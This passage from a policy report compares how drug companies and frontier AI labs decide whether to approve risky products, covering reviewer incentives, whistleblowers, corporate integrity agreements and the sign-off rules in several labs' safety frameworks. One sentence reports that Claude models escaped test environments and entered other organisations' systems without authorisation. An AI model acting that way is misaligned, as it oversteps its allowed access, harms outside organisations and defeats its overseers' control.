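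The 2.7% figure is too low, because three reviewers in the same company aren't independent. They read the same references, which marketing has usually chosen, and they may see one another's comments before they meet. If a reference is wrong, as the Paxil article was, they can all make the same mistake.

Suppose that 10% of faults come from evidence like this and that no reviewer can detect them. If each reviewer still catches 70% of all faults, each must catch about 78% of the detectable ones. All three will miss the same detectable fault only about 1% of the time, but they will also miss every fault that comes from the shared evidence. If the company submits all 1,000 faulty items, about 110 get through instead of 27. If it doesn't submit 200 of them, the total rises to 288.

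Even the approved labelling is shared evidence of this kind, because the FDA relies partly on the company's safety data to keep it current. The Avandia charge concerned data missing from GSK's periodic reports to the agency, although the Justice Department acknowledged that GSK had supplied the data in other forms. If a company did withhold data on a serious risk from the FDA, the company's regulatory reviewer could compare every brochure with the labelling, find no discrepancy and approve them all.

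More reviewers of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Giving one of them different evidence, such as the full list of trials, including the unpublished ones, would help more. For material that nobody submits, the company has to look outside the review system. Alaska alleged that Pfizer sent hundreds of thousands of high-dose Bextra samples to specialists who could only have used them off-label. If so, someone at Pfizer could have found the problem by comparing the shipping records with the approved uses.

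## Commercial pressure on reviewers and the remedies imposed after settlements

Someone at Pfizer who compared Bextra's shipping records with the drug's approved uses would have had to take the result to managers who wanted Bextra to sell. Promotional reviewers face a milder version of this problem every week. Their employer profits from the material they approve and also decides their pay, promotions and whether they keep their jobs.

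### What each side gains or loses

The headline "Drug A cuts events by a third" shows how differently one decision can affect the people involved.

| | Approval | Refusal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketer | More sales, and often a larger bonus | Wasted work and a weaker campaign | Lost launch time |
| Reviewer | A quiet week, but blame if the FDA objects | An argument, and little credit | More time to check, and complaints about slowness |
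| Executive | Revenue this year, with any penalty perhaps years away | Lower revenue and less legal risk | A missed forecast |

When a reviewer refuses to approve a promotional piece, marketing can estimate the lost sales, produce the advertising agency's bill and point out that a competitor runs a similar headline. The benefit of a correct refusal is harder to show, because the reviewer can't prove that the FDA would have objected.

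The incentives can also make reviewers too strict. A reviewer who gets no share of the extra sales but takes the blame for a warning letter has a reason to refuse lawful claims that look slightly risky. Manatt's advice to propose alternatives instead of just refusing suggests that some reviewers do this. Before 2025, however, the FDA sent so few letters that a reviewer was much more likely to annoy colleagues by refusing a claim than to draw a letter by approving one.

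Delay matters most around a launch. If the advertisement would bring in $50,000 of profit a week, a three-week argument costs the company $150,000 even if marketing wins it. Marketers therefore have a reason to accept a weaker headline today, or to pressure whichever reviewer is delaying approval.

Direct evidence on how companies treat their reviewers is scarce. None of the 55 whistleblowers in Kesselheim and colleagues' study of off-label marketing worked as a reviewer. Most of the evidence comes from sales staff, managers and compliance officers, who do different jobs from reviewers but face the same commercial pressure.

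### Working with marketing or apart from it

In February 2012, the health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) held a discussion with 42 compliance professionals from 23 drug companies. All 23 were under corporate integrity agreements, the contracts companies accept when they settle fraud cases. According to *HHS OIG* (2012), Policy & Medicine's summary of the event, the participants strongly favoured working closely with the business. They said compliance staff with "a seat at the table" when colleagues plan sales and marketing can spot risks before anyone acts on them. They suggested placing compliance staff in business units and including people from those units on compliance committees.

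The same reasoning applies to promotional review, where a doctor who hears about the Drug A campaign in its first week can explain why "events" is a bad word before anyone has designed a page around it. Marketers are also more likely to ask someone they know a difficult question. Many participants in the OIG discussion said riding along with sales representatives rarely uncovered violations, but they valued it because it got the two groups talking.

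A reviewer who helped plan a campaign may find it hard to reject. They may have suggested the headline, and they have to work with the same marketers on the next campaign. The UK code partly addresses this by barring the person responsible for drawing up material from certifying it.

The US government has moved towards keeping compliance officers, at least, more separate from the rest of the business. Dunn, a lawyer at Skadden, reports in *HHS Corporate Integrity Agreements* that three of the five 2022 agreements with drug and device makers let OIG limit a compliance officer's other duties. Dunn warns that an "overly siloed" compliance programme may lose the benefits of managing all of a company's risks together.

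Both sides have a point, and a company can involve reviewers early without giving marketing power over them. Reviewers can attend planning meetings as long as marketing has no say in their pay, appraisal or final decision. A large company could also have one reviewer advise on a campaign and another approve it. However, the participants in the OIG discussion were describing their own jobs and offered no measurements. A company could learn more by checking whether reviewers who join planning meetings approve more misleading pieces than those who don't.

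### GlaxoSmithKline's sales bonuses

Companies can also reduce the pressure at its source by changing what they pay their sales staff for. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tried this with its US representatives. Until 2011 they had individual targets based on the number of prescriptions doctors wrote, according to BioSpace's *GlaxoSmithKline Updates U.S. Sales Incentive Program Amid Layoffs*. GSK's press release *GlaxoSmithKline to Change Way it Pays U.S. Drug Sales Reps* announced that bonuses would instead depend mainly on service to customers, which the company would judge partly by customers' feedback and by how well representatives followed its values.

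PMLive reports that GSK extended its Patient First scheme to the UK in 2012. In December 2013, GSK announced that by early 2015 it would drop individual targets for all sales staff worldwide who work directly with prescribers (GSK, 2013). It had pleaded guilty in the US the year before and was now accused of paying almost $500 million in bribes in China.

Under the new system, pay still depended partly on how the whole business performed. But sharing the reward greatly weakens each person's incentive to mislead a doctor. If 200 representatives share a bonus pool equally, one whose exaggerated claim adds $10,000 to the pool receives only $50 of that amount.

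It is unclear whether the scheme reduced misconduct. GSK itself reported that two years of experience in the US suggested significantly better interactions with customers and higher satisfaction. But satisfaction is a poor measure of honesty, because a doctor may be happy with a representative who exaggerates. A better test would have compared complaints about off-label promotion before and after the change.

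In October 2014, after its operating profit had fallen 37 percent over nine months, GSK announced a restructuring to cut costs by £1 billion. BioSpace attributes at least some of the drop to pressure on prices in the US, especially for the asthma drug Advair, so the drop isn't good evidence that the bonus scheme hurt sales.

GSK partly reversed the policy, starting in July 2019. Individual sales targets would again determine the variable pay of representatives selling specialty drugs, including cancer drugs, in the US, the UK and Canada. GSK kept a cap on variable pay and promised training and monitoring. It said the change would help it "attract and retain the best sales force talent".

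This explanation suggests that a company will struggle to keep such a policy if its competitors don't follow. Good salespeople can earn more elsewhere, and only that company risks losing them. An AI lab that stopped rewarding staff for launches while its rivals continued might have similar trouble.

The scheme also applied only to sales staff, so a reviewer whose bonus depends on company profits still gains a little from each approval.

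### What happened to employees who complained

Pay can put pressure on honest employees even if nobody threatens them. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 whistleblowers for *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*. Eleven had initially refused to take part in the conduct that led to their cases. Company insiders who refused said their results began to lag behind those of colleagues whose sales the schemes had boosted.

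The 26 whistleblowers came from 17 federal cases that companies settled between January 2001 and March 2009. Eight cases involved off-label marketing, and the others concerned matters such as pricing, rebates and kickbacks. Twenty-two were employees of the accused company, including nine executives or middle managers.

Of those 22 insiders, 18 first tried to fix the problem internally by talking to their superiors, filing a complaint or both. Four were told that the conduct was legal. Twelve said that their superiors dismissed the complaint and told them to do as instructed. One described taking the concern to the head of the department, two national directors and an executive vice president, and eventually to the chief executive, the chief medical officer and the president.

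Eighteen insiders also said the company put pressure on them after they complained. One got a harder sales territory, where missed targets could later have served as a reason for dismissal. Others described isolation, threats or offers of money, and five lost their jobs. By the end, only two of the 22 still worked in the drug industry. The whistleblowers' payments ranged from $100,000 to $42 million after legal fees and taxes, with a median of $3 million, but most considered theirs small for the time and damage involved.

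Sixteen of the 22 noticed the misconduct after joining a new company or moving to a new position. Newcomers may see problems that their colleagues have stopped noticing. If so, review committees might benefit from rotating their members or occasionally borrowing a reviewer from another part of the company.

The Drug & Device Law blog post *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) dismissed the study as policy advocacy and a mere summary of conversations with 26 people. The study did consist of interviews, and its stated limitations include the possibility that the whistleblowers misremembered events or tried to look good. All 26 said the financial reward had not motivated them to take part in the lawsuit, but at least 20 received more than $1 million, which is a reason to doubt them.

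The choice of interviewees is a more serious limitation. Employees whose companies listened had little reason to sue. Suppose 1,000 people complain, their companies fix 980 of the problems, and the other 20 people become whistleblowers. Interviews with those 20 would suggest that companies always ignore complaints. Kesselheim and colleagues therefore provide good evidence of how an internal complaint can fail, but not of how often it does.

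### What a misleading claim must earn in the UK

Executives have less reason to ignore such complaints if the company expects to lose money from breaking the rules. In the UK, industry charges for breaches are far too small to have that effect. They averaged €701,000 a year from 2004 to 2012, according to Zetterqvist and colleagues. PMCPA found a breach in 597 cases over those nine years, so the charges averaged about €10,600 a case.

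Even €10,600 is probably too high for a typical case. The total includes the cost of audits and corrective notices, and may include charges to companies whose complaints against competitors failed. PMCPA also charges separately for each matter within a case, and the average was about €4,600 per matter.

A company profits from a misleading claim if the extra profit exceeds the charge multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For example, if each additional patient on Drug A brings in €500 in profit, the extra profit is €500 times the number of patients the claim adds.

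| Chance of a ruling against the claim | Expected charge | Extra patients needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €10,600 | 22 |
| 50% | €5,300 | 11 |
| 10% | €1,060 | 3 |

A national campaign that won fewer than three extra patients would hardly be worth running. If the misleading headline brought in 1,000 extra patients, it would earn €500,000. With a 10% chance of a ruling, the charge would have to exceed €5 million, about 470 times the average charge, to make the headline unprofitable.

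These charges help fund the complaints system and were never designed as a deterrent. They don't cover its full cost, so companies also pay an annual levy. PMCPA halves the charge for a company that reports its own breach. At the rate Zetterqvist and colleagues give, about €3,600 per matter, this saves about €1,800, which is too little to persuade a company to report itself.

After a ruling against it, the company also has to withdraw the material, and reprinting a brochure could easily cost more than the charge. The PMCPA describes publicity as its main sanction. It advertises the most serious breaches in the professional press, and a company may also face an audit or a public reprimand. Three rulings between 2004 and 2012 led to temporary suspension from the industry association.

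Nobody knows how much business companies lose through this publicity. In the Drug A example, a ruling would have to cost the company about €5 million in lost business to deter it, because the charge alone can't. That is possible if doctors stop trusting the company's representatives, but unlikely if they never read the notice. The publicity evidently didn't deter the companies that repeated claims they had promised to drop. Others may have behaved better because of it, but that wouldn't appear in the case reports.

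### US settlements

Zetterqvist and colleagues report that the US Justice Department recovered nearly $10.5 billion from whistleblower suits between January 2009 and September 2012. They put this at 0.8% of US prescription drug sales, about 160 times the equivalent share in the UK. The total may include suits against companies outside the drug industry, which would make the gap somewhat smaller.

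In a broader count published in JAMA, Arnold, Stewart and Beck found that 22 of 26 large drug companies paid a total of $33 billion in penalties for illegal activities between 2003 and 2016, as quoted in econsalut's *Cheap crime* (2020). The penalties exceeded 1% of revenue at only four companies: Schering-Plough, GSK, Allergan and Wyeth. The most common violations were in pricing, off-label marketing and kickbacks, according to UNC Charlotte's *Research shows price pharmaceutical firms pay for illegal practices*.

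Critics often argue that companies can easily afford these sums. Pfizer's $2.3 billion settlement in 2009 equalled less than three weeks of its sales, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. In *Twenty-seven Years of Pharmaceutical Industry*, the campaign group Public Citizen puts industry penalties from 1991 to 2017 at $38.6 billion, or 5% of the profits that the 11 largest companies made in just ten of those years.

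These comparisons show that the companies could pay, but not that breaking the law was profitable. Most of a drug company's sales are legal, so comparing a fine with total sales makes it look smaller than it is. The fine should be compared with the profit from the illegal promotion. If a company expects a 25% chance of paying $2.3 billion, the expected penalty is $575 million. That should deter a scheme that would earn $300 million but not one that would earn $1 billion. Outsiders rarely know either the profit or the chance of getting caught.

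Delay further weakens the deterrent. The whistleblowers in the interview study waited an average of 4.9 years from filing their case to its closure, and the conduct had begun before they filed. By the time a case closes, an executive who overrode the lawyer on a profitable campaign might have collected several bonuses and left. The shareholders who pay the penalty may not have owned shares when the campaign ran.

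### The QOL Medical agreement

The government therefore asks for a corporate integrity agreement as well as money. When a company accepts one, OIG agrees in return not to seek to exclude it from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes, according to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*. Exclusion would stop those programmes from paying for the company's drugs, and few drug companies could afford to lose that revenue.

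In a recent example, QOL Medical, which sells the drug Sucraid, and its chief executive, Frederick Cooper, signed a five-year *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with HHS OIG in November 2024.

The agreement requires QOL to have qualified staff review promotional material, as well as material on diseases and on how insurers pay for its drugs. It lists regulatory, medical and legal staff as examples of qualified staff, but doesn't require any of the three. QOL must design the process to properly address legal, regulatory and medical concerns and escalate them "when appropriate". The agreement doesn't specify who settles a disagreement or whether a manager may approve a piece over the lawyer's refusal, so even after a fraud settlement, the government left QOL to decide how much a reviewer's objection counts.

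The agreement is much more specific about the compliance officer, who must be a senior manager reporting directly to the chief executive. The officer can't be the general counsel or the chief financial officer, or work under either of them. The rule against working under the general counsel presumably exists because a company's lawyer has to defend the company, while a compliance officer may have to report it. The officer can go to the board at any time and must report to it at least quarterly. This access matters at QOL because the officer's boss, Cooper, is himself a party to the agreement. The board must also include independent members who aren't employees or executives.

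The agreement covers pay in less detail. QOL must have a written policy on pay for everyone in "promotional functions", which the agreement defines to include work on review committees. An outside firm must check whether the pay system is designed so that money doesn't inappropriately motivate people to "engage in or tolerate" improper promotion. The word "tolerate" fits reviewers, whose usual failure is to let something through. However, the firm has to describe incentive pay in detail only for sales representatives and their direct managers. QOL must also consider compliance with its policies when it evaluates any employee's performance.

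Other agreements go further. The law firm Sidley describes one from 2020 under which employees who break the law or company policy lose incentive pay for up to two future selling cycles. If the violation is "material", a term the agreement leaves undefined, they must also repay what they earned from the period when it happened. Dunn reports that one of the 2022 agreements required a scheme to recover annual performance pay after significant misconduct. A company that enforced rules like these could still penalize an executive who had collected the bonus before the violation came to light.

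**Management certifications** make senior staff answer for their own departments. Each year QOL's senior managers, including the head of marketing and the national sales director, must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, their part of the business complies with the rules. Anyone who can't sign has to explain why in writing. QOL must also set out what managers should read and check before signing, which makes it harder to sign without checking. A false certification can cost up to $50,000.

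Every year, the board must adopt a resolution, approved by each member, stating that it has made a reasonable inquiry and concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the company has an effective compliance programme. If the board can't agree to this, it must tell OIG why. Participants in the 2012 discussion said such resolutions led directors to ask more questions, including about their own potential liability.

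In the UK system, a doctor or pharmacist certifies one particular brochure, while QOL's sales director certifies a whole department's work for a year. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" protects a manager who deliberately avoided learning about problems. But the certificate also covers conversations and speaker events, which a UK signatory never sees.

**The disclosure log** addresses the problem many of the whistleblowers described. QOL must let staff report concerns anonymously to the compliance officer or someone else outside their chain of command, and must not retaliate against them. The officer must log each report within two business days. The log also records who is responsible for reviewing each report, what the company did about it and when it was resolved. OIG receives an annual summary of the relevant entries and can request the whole log.

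Complaints made through the programme are logged, so a manager can no longer suppress one without leaving a record. But the agreement doesn't clearly require anyone to log a complaint that an employee makes only to their own boss. Most of the insiders interviewed by Kesselheim and colleagues first complained internally, often to their superiors. A company that wants the log to work should require managers to pass such complaints on.

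### What the outside reviewers sample

QOL must hire an independent review organization, usually an accounting firm, law firm or consultancy, to test its compliance. QOL chooses the organization, which must certify its independence and list its past work for QOL. OIG can reject the choice or later order QOL to replace the organization. The reviewer still has a commercial reason to keep QOL happy, but it also has to satisfy OIG.

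Appendix B of the agreement sets out what the firm tests:

| Subject | Frequency | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Written systems and procedures in 16 areas, including review of material and pay | Years one and four, and after material changes | The procedures themselves |
| Call plans, which list the prescribers and institutions that representatives should visit | Every year | 40 entries from each plan |
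| Consulting, speaking and other paid work by health professionals | Every year | Ten activities |
| Free samples of the company's drugs | Every year | 40 instances for each product |
| Subjects that OIG chooses | Every year | Up to three |

This list includes promotional pieces only if OIG chooses them as one of its subjects. The firm could report that QOL has a sound procedure for reviewing brochures without checking whether the approved brochures are accurate. It might never identify a reviewer who regularly approved misleading headlines, as long as the paperwork was in order.

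The default tests seem designed to catch violations that never reach a review committee. For free samples, the firm compares the recipient's medical specialty with the drug's approved uses, which might have exposed the Bextra samples. Checking call plans could reveal that a company was sending representatives to doctors who had no approved use for the drug.

Small samples catch common problems but often miss rare ones. If 5% of the names on a call plan shouldn't be there, a random sample of 40 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% shouldn't, the chance falls to about 33%. If 5% of consulting activities have problems, a random sample of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one of those.

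QOL must also monitor itself. Its compliance staff, or other trained employees from outside the department they are checking, must spend at least ten full days a year with sales representatives, attend five speaker events, and review emails, call notes and messages from managers. The emails may be the most useful source, because a representative can behave well for a day while being observed. Mary Holloway, for example, gave instructions to promote Bextra to surgeons by email.

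For most failures to comply, OIG can charge QOL up to $2,500 a day, or about $900,000 a year. For more serious breaches, such as failing to hire the review organization, it can exclude QOL from federal health programmes for up to five years.

### What companies object to

The compliance officers at the 2012 discussion valued the management certifications in these agreements and expected their companies to keep them after the agreements ended. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *Compliance Officers To OIG* also reports that they supported certification by board members but wanted more flexibility in monitoring and in the outside reviews.

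Participants complained that the deadlines for new policies and training were so short that some companies used generic documents to meet them. Because companies had to certify that everyone had completed the training, they tended to choose computer courses, which are easy to track, even though participants thought small groups worked better. Participants also said the required monitoring could focus on the misconduct behind the settlement even after the company had found newer risks elsewhere.

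The companies that made these criticisms would save money if OIG relaxed the rules, but the criticisms are plausible. A training certificate proves only that someone finished a course, and a company will naturally choose the course whose completion is easiest to prove.

The QOL agreement partly answers the complaint about old risks. The company must reassess its risks every year, and OIG can change the additional subjects that the outside firm examines. QOL can also ask to replace some of that work with its own audits. The deadlines are still tight. QOL had 120 days to appoint its compliance officer, write its policies and set up its reporting programme. By the end of the fourth year, it must produce a board-approved plan for whether and how to continue the compliance programme afterwards. OIG doesn't usually release companies early for good performance, so the agreement will probably last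 the full five years.

### Repeat offending

Policy & Medicine quotes Gregory Demske, a senior OIG lawyer, as saying that OIG was "seeing some of the big companies a second and third time" and that a corporate integrity agreement was "not sufficient to deter further misconduct". Pfizer had entered three such agreements before it signed another in 2009. In the JAMA study, GSK had 27 separate penalties between 2003 and 2016, and UNC Charlotte reports that most of the companies engaged in illegal activities for four or more years.

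This suggests that certificates and outside reviews may not fix a company, but it doesn't prove that the agreements fail. Companies sign them after getting into serious trouble, so we should expect these companies to reoffend more often than others. The outside reviews may also uncover violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden. And because cases take years, a second settlement can concern conduct from before the first agreement. The Neurontin case took eight years to get from complaint to guilty plea, so any agreement signed in between would have looked like a failure once the plea was entered.

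OIG's strongest threat, excluding a company from Medicare and Medicaid, also lacks credibility against large companies. If OIG excluded Pfizer, patients in those programs would lose access to drugs that only Pfizer makes. Public Citizen knew of no case in which the government had excluded a parent company for illegal activities.

In 2010 the government announced that it would pursue individuals instead of excluding whole companies. At least 12 drug and device companies lobbied against a bill that would have made it easier to exclude executives, including those who had left the company where the fraud took place. The industry's trade association argued that exclusion should apply only to people who knew about significant wrongdoing and did nothing to stop it.

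The QOL agreement applies some of this pressure through a contract. Cooper, the chief executive, signed for himself as well as for the company, and the agreement defines "QOL" to include both. OIG could therefore exclude him personally for a material breach, and that threat is more credible than a threat to exclude a company like Pfizer.

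## Who signs off on AI models, and what outside rules require

QOL Medical's agreement with the government specifies whom the compliance officer reports to and what the board must certify. AI labs mostly write such rules themselves, in published policies called safety frameworks. These describe how a lab tests new models for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and which safeguards the lab wants in place before it goes ahead. Some also name the person who decides whether to go ahead.

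Suppose a lab has just finished Model A, which is unusually good at biology. Its safeguards block most dangerous requests, but the safety staff think a determined amateur could get around them. They want another month of work, but the launch is in ten days. Drug A's reviewers could settle such an argument by checking the approved label, but the safety staff have only the lab's own tests and framework.

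### Five labs compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the fullest comparison of who decides at each lab, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's grades are the opinions of a seven-member panel. Its comparison is more reliable than the grades because it quotes the frameworks and gives page numbers. The table below adds the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, neither of which the comparison uses.

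| Lab | Main evidence | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person they designate | The board | Significant new agents and some other cases |
| Anthropic | Risk Report and feedback on it | In-house experts, usually outsiders too | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No general power described, but the board and a trust must approve in one case | Models above a certain level of risk |
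| Google DeepMind | Risk assessment, plus a safety case for critical capabilities | Not specified | "The appropriate governance function" | Not specified | Included, but no named approver |
| Meta | Assessment of the remaining risk | Research or product teams, with multidisciplinary reviewers "as needed" | Chief AI Officer | Board oversees compliance, with unspecified powers over releases | Internal use reports |
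| xAI | Benchmark results | Nobody named | Not specified | Nobody named | Plans to publish information about it |

The index doesn't cover Microsoft, so it offers no comparable account of who approves that company's models.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff would first run automated tests on Model A. They would put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. If the group wanted more evidence, it could ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

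The framework has two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat. If Model A reaches the High threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or conclude that the safeguards aren't good enough and propose changes.

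The group only advises. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. They can also decide without the group, because OpenAI doesn't want it to be able to "filibuster". The advisers therefore couldn't delay Model A's launch by taking another month over their report. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is similar to Manatt's advice that promotional reviewers shouldn't slow the business team down.

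The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before anyone deploys a High-capability model. But the chief executive decides whether Model A's safeguards meet that standard. The chief executive can therefore comply with the rule and still overrule the advisers, by concluding that the safeguards are sufficient.

The framework's appendix on decisions lets the board reverse the decision, although the Future of Life Institute describes the board's Safety and Security Committee as having that power. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the appendix doesn't require OpenAI to tell it about a disagreement before launch. OpenAI could switch Model A off after a reversal, but it couldn't take back any instructions the model had already given to an amateur.

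The committee is somewhat independent of the managers it oversees. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and its remit covers all of OpenAI, including the company that sells the models. Zico Kolter chairs it. Paul Christiano, a new member, has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and will be a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

OpenAI also keeps better records of disagreements than the drug rules require. It documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to some limits on sensitive information. OpenAI promises to publish its own reasoning for major releases, but the framework doesn't clearly require it to disclose that the advisers objected.

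The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the chief executive's power to overrule the group. That would help, but probably less than it seems if leadership still chose the members, because an executive who expected a refusal could appoint more agreeable advisers at the end of the year.

In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and reassigned the team's duties, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. That team had compiled the safeguards report for GPT-5. The Safety Advisory Group is a separate body, but its advice depends on the quality of the reports it receives.

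### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the officer then receive the report and the feedback, and judge whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

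The Future of Life Institute, which used the April version of the policy, says the chief executive makes the final decision. In the July version, that decision belongs to both the chief executive and the officer. On a plain reading, the officer could stop Model A by withholding approval, much as a UK signatory can stop a brochure. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and the officer would be refusing their own boss. Anthropic's description of the officer's job also doesn't require any qualification, whereas the UK rules for signatories do.

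The approval also covers more than a UK certificate does. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering several models every three to six months, so Model A might come out between reports. If Model A were significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic had already analysed publicly, the company would have to publish a separate analysis of it. The officer's duties also include approving "relevant" deployment decisions, but Anthropic has no equivalent of the UK rule that a named person must certify the final form of every item.

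The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its stated mission, normally hear about the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report, but only when an argument about what Anthropic calls marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The argument is that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger, given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

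It makes sense to require more signatures here because the argument is tempting. Drug marketers use a version of it when they point to a competitor's similar headline. However, the clause doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they can avoid the extra approval by justifying the release on other grounds.

OpenAI's framework allows for the same argument on different terms. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The framework doesn't require a board vote.

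Labs can also change the standards they judge models by. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in narrower circumstances. One is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic can still choose to pause at other times. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally.

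Drug A's reviewers can't rewrite the approved labelling when it conflicts with a promotional headline, but AI labs can change their own policies. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were improvements, and a lab should update its rules when it learns something new about its models. Anthropic's board has to approve each change after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides, so the chief executive controls both the rule and its application.

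### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework, last updated in April 2026, allows a public release only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached a critical level of capability, that function must also consider a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The framework doesn't identify the function. An earlier version named three councils that could approve plans: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

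The institute found it unclear which body, if any, could block a release that Google's executives wanted. If Model A's reviewers objected, outsiders couldn't tell whose refusal would be binding. Google may well have precise internal rules on this, since a company of its size could hardly release products without them.

Meta's April 2026 framework is clearer and gives the decision to fewer people. The relevant research or product teams review the assessment of Model A's remaining risk, and a multidisciplinary team joins them "as needed". The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. Deployment also requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, and the director works under that officer, so the Chief AI Officer effectively makes the final decision.

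Unlike a drug company with a standing review committee, Meta can decide case by case whether it needs reviewers from several fields. The Chief AI Officer is presumably under pressure to release Meta's models. If so, the person who would gain most from launching Model A on time also judges whether it is safe. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework doesn't establish whether the board can stop or reverse a release.

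xAI's framework, from August 2025, has the least to offer a safety employee who objects to Model A. It links deployment to benchmark results and lets the company limit some functions to trusted users or temporarily shut systems down. It gives named risks to "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing them. However, it doesn't define who approves a release, and it allows that a model's expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". That is true of any useful product, but somebody has to do the weighing. xAI may have since published a fuller document to satisfy new laws, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

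### Use inside the company

Unlike a misleading drug advertisement, which does no harm until it is published, an AI model can do harm before its release, because staff give it tools and let it act. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

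OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents that only its own staff use if they are significant and substantially advance what AI can do. Critical models need safeguards even during development. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If it isn't clear whether the Preparedness Framework applies to a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides, which is one of the few questions on which it does more than advise.

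The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. Anthropic's policy also has a timing weakness, at least for people outside the company. Once Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. If staff started using such a model on 1 March and the company reached that conclusion on 20 March, the analysis would be due on 19 April, after seven weeks of use.

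Anthropic's next Risk Report must then address how the company made any such decision that earlier reports didn't cover, and whether that decision still looks reasonable. At a minimum, the reports must include internal models that carry out large-scale research without human involvement. These disclosures are useful, and few drug companies publish anything similar about their own decisions. But they can't replace approval beforehand, and the published policy is less specific about who must agree before staff start using a model.

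Google DeepMind has recently extended its framework to internal use, but its rule about the "appropriate governance function" is for external deployments. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for reports on internal use, and xAI intends to publish information about its own internal use. None of this specifies whose permission a team at those three labs needs to start using Model A.

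### State laws and the European code

Three US states have passed laws that require large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute's side-by-side extracts show that the laws share much of their wording. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow these processes.

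| Rule | When it applies | Does it bind? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes | No annual audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes | Annual audit by a third party |
| EU code of practice | Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Signing is optional, but the AI Act behind it binds | Reports to the EU's AI Office, and possible evaluation of models by the Commission |
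| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | No | Outside auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the dates for New York and California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), gives the Illinois audit date and describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers.

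None of the three laws, as the institute quotes them, specifies who at a lab should make the decision, so OpenAI can comply by describing a process in which the chief executive may reject the experts' advice. SB 53 also obliges a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, which makes an ambitious framework riskier for the company than one that promises less. A lab that overruled its advisers could break the law if it had promised to release no model without their agreement, but not if it had promised only to hear their advice.

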